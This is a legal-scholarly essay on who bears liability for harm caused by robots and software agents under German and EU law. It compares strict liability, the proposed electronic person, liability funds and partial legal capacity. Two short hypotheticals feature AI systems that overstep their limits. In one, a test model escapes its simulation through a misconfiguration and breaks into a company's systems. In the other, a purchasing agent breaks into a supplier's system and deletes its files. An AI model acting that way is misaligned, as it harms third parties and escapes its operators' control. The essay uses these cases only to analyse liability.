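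### Whether courts could create the rule themselves

Linardatos seems to think that courts could reach at least part of this result under existing law. He examines a method he calls induction, in which a court derives a general principle from several statutes instead of extending one of them. His doubts about the enumeration principle also suggest this view. But he discusses the limits of induction too, and he drafts legislation on how to attribute the behaviour of autonomous systems, so it is not clear that he thinks courts could simply adopt the complete catch-all rule.

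German courts have been cautious about extending strict liability by analogy for more than a century. In 1912 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, refused to do so for airships after a storm tore a Zeppelin from its moorings and a spectator was hurt. Parliament introduced strict liability for aircraft ten years later. Mayrhofer likewise defends the enumeration principle in general and leaves new strict liability to parliament. A court is more likely to follow her view than Linardatos's, even if he is right about method.

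Insurance is another reason to wait for parliament. A court can order the courier firm to pay, but it cannot require every operator to take out insurance or set a general cap on compensation. Linardatos doubts that strict liability presupposes insurability, and the pet rule in § 833 supports him, since it makes keepers strictly liable without requiring them to insure. But a small operator without insurance might be unable to pay for a lifetime of care, which would leave strict liability worth little to the victim. Insurers may also hesitate to cover operators if one bad update could cause accidents across a whole fleet. Thöne discusses compulsory insurance as a supplement to fault-based liability.

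### The European proposals

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. It distinguished between frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator, like the courier firm, has some control over the risk and benefits from using the system. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, as the navigation company might. Operators of high-risk systems would have needed insurance, and compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of all other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault.

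Under this model, the pedestrian's claim depends on whether delivery robots are on the list of high-risk systems. A list gives operators and insurers certainty, but it goes out of date. Linardatos's rule would cover new machines at once, but would lead to disputes about whether they meet its conditions. His activity-level argument supports strict liability more clearly for frontend operators than for backend operators, who do not usually decide how many hours a robot runs.

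The European Commission took a more cautious approach in the AI liability directive it proposed in September 2022, which kept fault-based liability. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have helped victims only if the operator had been careless. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

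Germany could still introduce Linardatos's rule unilaterally. The 2024 Product Liability Directive sets uniform rules for defective products but, as Linardatos noted in Salzburg, it does not affect claims based on something other than a defect. A claim based on the operation of a machine would be such a claim.

### An AI agent in someone else's computer system

Linardatos counts software agents among his actants, so his rule can also be applied to harm that involves no robot. Suppose an AI developer tests how well its model can attack computer systems. The test is meant to run in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration connects the model to the internet, and the model breaks into the systems of a German company not involved in the test. The company sues under German law.

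The developer is also the operator here, because it ran the model for its own tests. It created the danger, controlled how many tests took place and could have stopped them, while the outside company had no say. No special strict liability statute covers such break-ins in general, although a claim under data protection law might take priority if personal data leaked. Most conditions of the catch-all rule therefore seem to be met. The rule also requires that the risk would have remained despite proper care, which is doubtful because a correct configuration might have kept the model off the internet.

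The German company might not need the rule, because it could argue that the misconfiguration was careless. Its main difficulty would be that, if it had to pay experts to examine its systems but lost no data, a court might treat the cost as purely financial loss, which § 823(1) does not cover. Strict liability would not help either if it covered only personal injury and property damage, as the existing rules for cars and animals do.

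The result could differ if a business used a correctly configured agent for ordinary purchasing and the agent unforeseeably broke into a supplier's system and deleted its files. German courts have treated the deletion of stored data as property damage. If the business had taken every reasonable precaution and had no contract with the supplier, the supplier would have no claim against it under § 823, but could have one under Linardatos's rule.

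## Whether an electronic person should carry the liability

The catch-all rule works best when a victim can point to one operator, and less well when several firms run a system together and nobody can separate their contributions. For such cases Linardatos considers an electronic person, or ePerson. This would be a registered legal entity with its own liability fund or insurance, and the law would attribute the harm a system causes to it. The victim would claim against this entity without first finding out which firm was responsible. Linardatos calls this a "one-stop-shop approach". He says he does not mean a person in the philosophical or moral sense, so the proposal does not require anyone to believe that the machine thinks or deserves protection.

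The European Parliament had considered the idea before his book appeared. In 2017 it suggested electronic personhood for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin write in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility* that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would have paid into a liability fund under this plan. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its view, and its proposal on operators' liability started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

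### Why a legal person need not be human

On the traditional view, rights and duties belong to people, and companies are a special case. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, perhaps the most influential German jurist of the nineteenth century, wrote that only individual human beings have legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties. But he recognised that associations and corporations existed, so he let the state give them a legal personality they did not have by nature. Linardatos concludes that even a jurist who put humans at the centre of the law had a way to make something else a legal person. Under Savigny's theory, a machine would need an act of the state to become a legal person, but its lack of a will would not rule this out.

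Otto von Gierke, usually seen as Savigny's opponent, held that associations are real beings, not legal inventions. But he too thought that only the law decides what counts as a legal person, though he accepted customary law as sufficient. He could imagine a legal order that gave personality to gods, animals, plots of land or documents. He disliked the idea and thought that lawyers who gave personality to something without a will had lost touch with reality. Linardatos quotes this criticism at the start of his book and asks whether it still holds for machines.

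Linardatos also agrees with a growing number of authors that even humans have legal capacity because the law attributes it to them. In *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Hawighorst (2026) likewise writes that the legislature attributes legal personality, as lawyers understand it today. If that is right, the German parliament may create an ePerson. But the same argument would let it give legal personality to lampposts, so the argument doesn't show that parliament should create one.

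### What it costs to divide a loss

Linardatos takes much of the justification for an ePerson from economics. He describes the ePerson as a hub for the firms involved and draws on Ronald Coase, the British economist who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could simply trade with one another. Coase answered that trading itself has costs, because people have to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. A firm saves some of these costs, since its employees do not negotiate a new contract for every task. It grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

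Applied to accidents, the argument appears to be that firms running a system together have to settle who bears which part of each loss. If every pair of firms makes its own agreement, four firms need six agreements and ten firms need 45. If each firm deals only with a central entity, ten firms need ten agreements, and a firm that joins later needs one.

The main alternative is joint and several liability, which Linardatos compares with the ePerson in a separate section of the chapter. Under this rule, the victim can demand the whole amount from any one of the liable parties, and whoever pays can recover from the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery robot causes a loss of €100,000 and that its maker, the navigation company, the map company and the courier firm are all liable. The pedestrian sues the courier firm, which pays her €100,000 and claims against the other three.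 After hearing experts, the courts assign 40 per cent to the maker, 30 to the navigation company, 20 to the map company and 10 to the courier firm, so the courier firm gets €90,000 back. But if each of the three disputes costs €8,000, the accident costs the four firms €124,000 in total. If the map company is bankrupt, the others must cover its €20,000 in proportion to their own shares, and the courier firm bears €12,500 of the loss instead of €10,000.

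With a fund, the four firms would agree on the same percentages beforehand and pay into the fund. It pays the pedestrian €100,000 and spends, say, €4,000 on handling the claim, for a total of €104,000. If the map company later goes bankrupt, this does no harm as long as it has already paid its contributions. The pedestrian receives the same sum with or without the fund, so thus far only the firms benefit. The fund helps her if she no longer has to prove that a particular firm is liable, and Linardatos expects an ePerson to ease victims' problems of proof.

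However, fixed shares can make the firms less careful. Suppose the map company can prevent the accident with a check costing €30,000. If a court would discover this and make the company pay the full €100,000, the check is worth the cost. If the company pays a fixed 20 per cent, preventing the accident saves it only €20,000, so it skips the check.

But a court can single out the map company only if someone can establish what went wrong. Otherwise, German law divides the loss equally by default (§ 426 BGB). Each of the four firms then bears €25,000, so the €30,000 check still isn't worth it to the map company. A fund therefore weakens incentives most where the cause of an accident is easy to find, and least where the association risk or the networking risk is strong. In his chapter on contracts, Linardatos names the latter situations as a possible use for an artificial person.

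He also wants to preserve "individual" incentives and to determine each party's contribution automatically. He might mean that the fund would use the robots' logs to count how often the map feed reported obstacles that were not there, and raise the map company's contribution the following year. Such errors are far more common than accidents, so the fund could learn something about how careful each firm is even if it never found out what caused a particular accident.

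Coase's theory also gives a reason for doubt. People set up firms because it saves them money, and the four companies could already found a limited company (GmbH) or buy a joint insurance policy. If they haven't, the savings may be small, or victims may bear much of the cost of unclear responsibility while taking no part in the companies' negotiations. Only the second explanation supports a new statute.

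### Licence, register and money

Linardatos combines two ways in which German law creates legal persons. In a concession system, an authority decides whether to approve each entity, as Savigny wanted. In a normative system, the statute lists the conditions and any entity that meets them can demand registration, as with a GmbH. An ePerson would need both a licence and an entry in a register, so that victims could identify it. It would also need a stated purpose. Representatives and administrators would act for it, since in practice somebody has to receive the pedestrian's claim, instruct lawyers and file for insolvency if the money runs out.

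The money could come from equity or insurance. Linardatos leaves the choice to the legislature, which could also combine them, but he considers some entry cost indispensable, apparently as a sign that the founders are serious. Equity must stay in the entity, because a fund that its founders could empty would be worthless to victims. Requiring equity also ties up a lot of capital. The fleet of a thousand robots in the earlier example causes €90,000 of expected harm a year, and each serious injury costs €300,000. If each robot were a separate ePerson with enough equity for one such injury, the fleet would need €300 million. An insurer could cover the fleet for the expected harm plus its costs and profit, unless it feared that one bad update would injure many people at once.

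There would also be technical conditions, and Linardatos discusses the robustness of the software and whether its makers can update it. His draft statute begins with rules common to all artificial legal persons and adds special ones for "synthetic organisations". These organisations matter to him because some run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and may have no members who could be liable. The draft then sets out alternative rules for insurance and equity, as well as rules on court procedure and on attributing the behaviour of actants.

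An ePerson could easily become a way to avoid liability. A GmbH needs share capital of only €25,000, so if a separate, uninsured GmbH ran each robot, a pedestrian with a loss of €100,000 might recover a quarter of it. Linardatos therefore insists that the ePerson is not a way to shield individuals from liability. The most sensible reading is that a firm that was careless or sold a defective product remains liable alongside the ePerson. Germany could hardly decide otherwise for manufacturers, because the 2024 Product Liability Directive does not allow national law to limit their liability towards victims. Hawighorst seems less worried about abuse, since she discusses it under the heading "(no) danger of abuse", but a low capital requirement without compulsory insurance would justify concern.

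### Software agents that act for someone else

Teubner proposes a much smaller legal status, in which software agents have partial legal capacity, just enough to act on behalf of someone else. An agent could conclude a contract in its operator's name, and the law could treat its wrong decision like the mistake of a human helper. The agent would not need any money of its own, because the operator would pay even if the operator had been careful.

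He prefers this to strict liability, which in his view addresses the wrong danger. Strict liability covers dangerous things and applies even if nobody acted unlawfully. With software agents, he argues, the danger is a wrong decision, so liability should depend on whether the decision was unlawful. Sometimes a court can decide that only by weighing interests, for instance when software damages someone's reputation. Strict liability statutes also usually exclude purely financial loss, which he finds unacceptable here. These objections matter much more for software that trades shares or writes about people than for physical injuries such as a broken hip. For such software, his criticism also applies to Linardatos's catch-all rule if that rule keeps the usual limits.

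Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, reserve partial legal capacity for only one of three liability regimes. Their example is a Hong Kong investor who sued a broker for $23 million after a trading computer lost him more than $20 million in one day. If the broker had delegated his contractual duties to the computer and the computer breached them, the broker would be liable as if an employee had breached them. Only the user, here the broker, is liable under this regime, although manufacturers remain liable for defective products.

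Beckers and Teubner's second regime covers people and software whose work nobody can separate. In a case loosely based on the Panama Papers, journalists and a program search through leaked documents together and accuse an innocent company. The program worked as intended and the journalists checked its results properly. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the false accusation to the association of journalists and software as a whole. The victim would usually sue the producer of the software, which could then recover from the other participants according to their economic benefit and control. According to Ochs (2025), in *Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, their later German book lets the victim turn to any participant as a "one stop shop". Linardatos uses the same phrase and reaches nearly the same result, but Beckers and Teubner's solution relies on recourse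 between the participants, with all the costs of the €124,000 example.

They propose a fund for the networking risk. In the American stock market crash of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another within moments and multiplied the losses. A public agency would compensate the victims of such an event only if the programs had together broken a legal rule, so ordinary market losses would not be covered. Firms in the industry would pay into the fund in advance according to their market share. After a disaster, the agency could demand more from the firms best able to solve the problem, or order them to slow their programs down.

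Beckers and Teubner reject a uniform electronic person. They think full personality makes sense only for software that pursues its own interests, and they ask how anyone could find the responsible e-person in a network full of them. That is a good argument against making every robot a person, but a weaker one against an entity that stands for the whole network, as Linardatos's hub would. Someone would have to register the network's members, however. That is possible for the four firms behind a delivery robot but not for programs that happen to trade on the same afternoon, so an industry fund is the better solution for those programs.

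### Why others want no new status at all

In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, a reply to Teubner, the German legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019) argues that legal capacity for software is neither necessary nor suitable. The law can deal with collective responsibility without creating a new legal person. A manufacturer owes compensation for a defective product whatever its legal form. Auer also rejects the idea that anything that communicates must have legal capacity, and says she would sooner give it to forests, ponds and mudflats.

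In her view, legal capacity is unsuitable because liability works by threatening people with costs, and software does not respond to such threats. Programmers could make an agent take account of debts on its own fictitious capital, but they could equally program it not to commit the wrong. This is a convincing argument against expecting a robot to drive more carefully because it might be sued. It does not defeat Teubner's proposal, in which the operator pays and can choose a better agent, or Linardatos's, in which firms finance the fund.

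Auer is also less troubled by the liability gap. She writes that most accidental losses go uncompensated without causing a scandal, and she expects courts and scholars to develop stricter duties and rules of proof for software. Her description of private law is correct, but it doesn't explain why the pedestrian should lose the claim she would have had against a careless human courier.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin object to the ePerson even if it compensates every victim. They argue that nothing can be responsible without enough reason, freedom and autonomy, and they do not expect even complex AI systems to reach that level soon. They are partly answering Andreas Matthias, whose book argues that certain forms of AI can bear responsibility. Linardatos makes no such claim, and a GmbH can be liable for damages even though it has no reason or freedom apart from that of the people who run it. But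 the philosophers have a point about language. If people hear that the robot is "responsible", they may stop asking who deployed it, and the name "electronic person" makes this more likely than "liability fund" would.

Lawyers have raised more practical objections. Linardatos cites a 2020 article by Thomas Riehm as a clear plea against the ePerson, alongside a Europe-wide open letter against legal status for robots. Thöne also rejects the ePerson, and the reviewer in *Thöne, Meik, Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* finds his reasons compelling. An ePerson without assets of its own would be useless to victims. The reviewer recalls the deodand, an old English rule under which an object that had caused harm could be sold for the victim's benefit. In the nineteenth century, strict liability combined with insurance replaced it. Linardatos meets the objection about assets by requiring equity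 or insurance, but the English example suggests that victims would be compensated mainly through the insurance.

### Whether the fund needs a person, and who fills it

A fund needs a legal person to own its money and appear in court as the defendant, but this need not be a new kind of legal person. An insurer, an association or a public agency can already do this. For example, German motor insurers run an association that compensates the victims of hit-and-run drivers. An ePerson could add an entity made for one particular network, with its own records and with payments that depend on that network's accidents. This might be worth the effort for a stable group of firms when nobody can separate each firm's part in the damage. For an ordinary delivery robot, compulsory insurance for the operator would be simpler.

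The proposals differ more over who pays. If a wrongful decision by the robot causes the €100,000 loss, the courier firm pays all of it under Teubner's rule. Under Beckers and Teubner's second regime, the producer normally pays first and then recovers from the others. Under their third, the whole industry pays, including firms that had nothing to do with the accident. Linardatos's ePerson would spread the loss among the firms in the network. On Auer's view, the pedestrian bears the loss unless someone breached a duty or sold a defective product.

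The larger the group that pays, the less each firm gains from being careful. A map company that pays a tenth of an industry fund saves €10,000 by preventing the accident, compared with €20,000 in the four firms' fund. Under Beckers and Teubner's proposal, the agency's power to order changes can make up for some of this, if the agency knows which changes would help. Making the courier firm pay everything gives it the strongest reason to take care. But the courier firm may be unable to check the map data, and the map company has little reason to check it unless the courier firm's contract makes the map company pay for errors or someone can prove that the data was defective.
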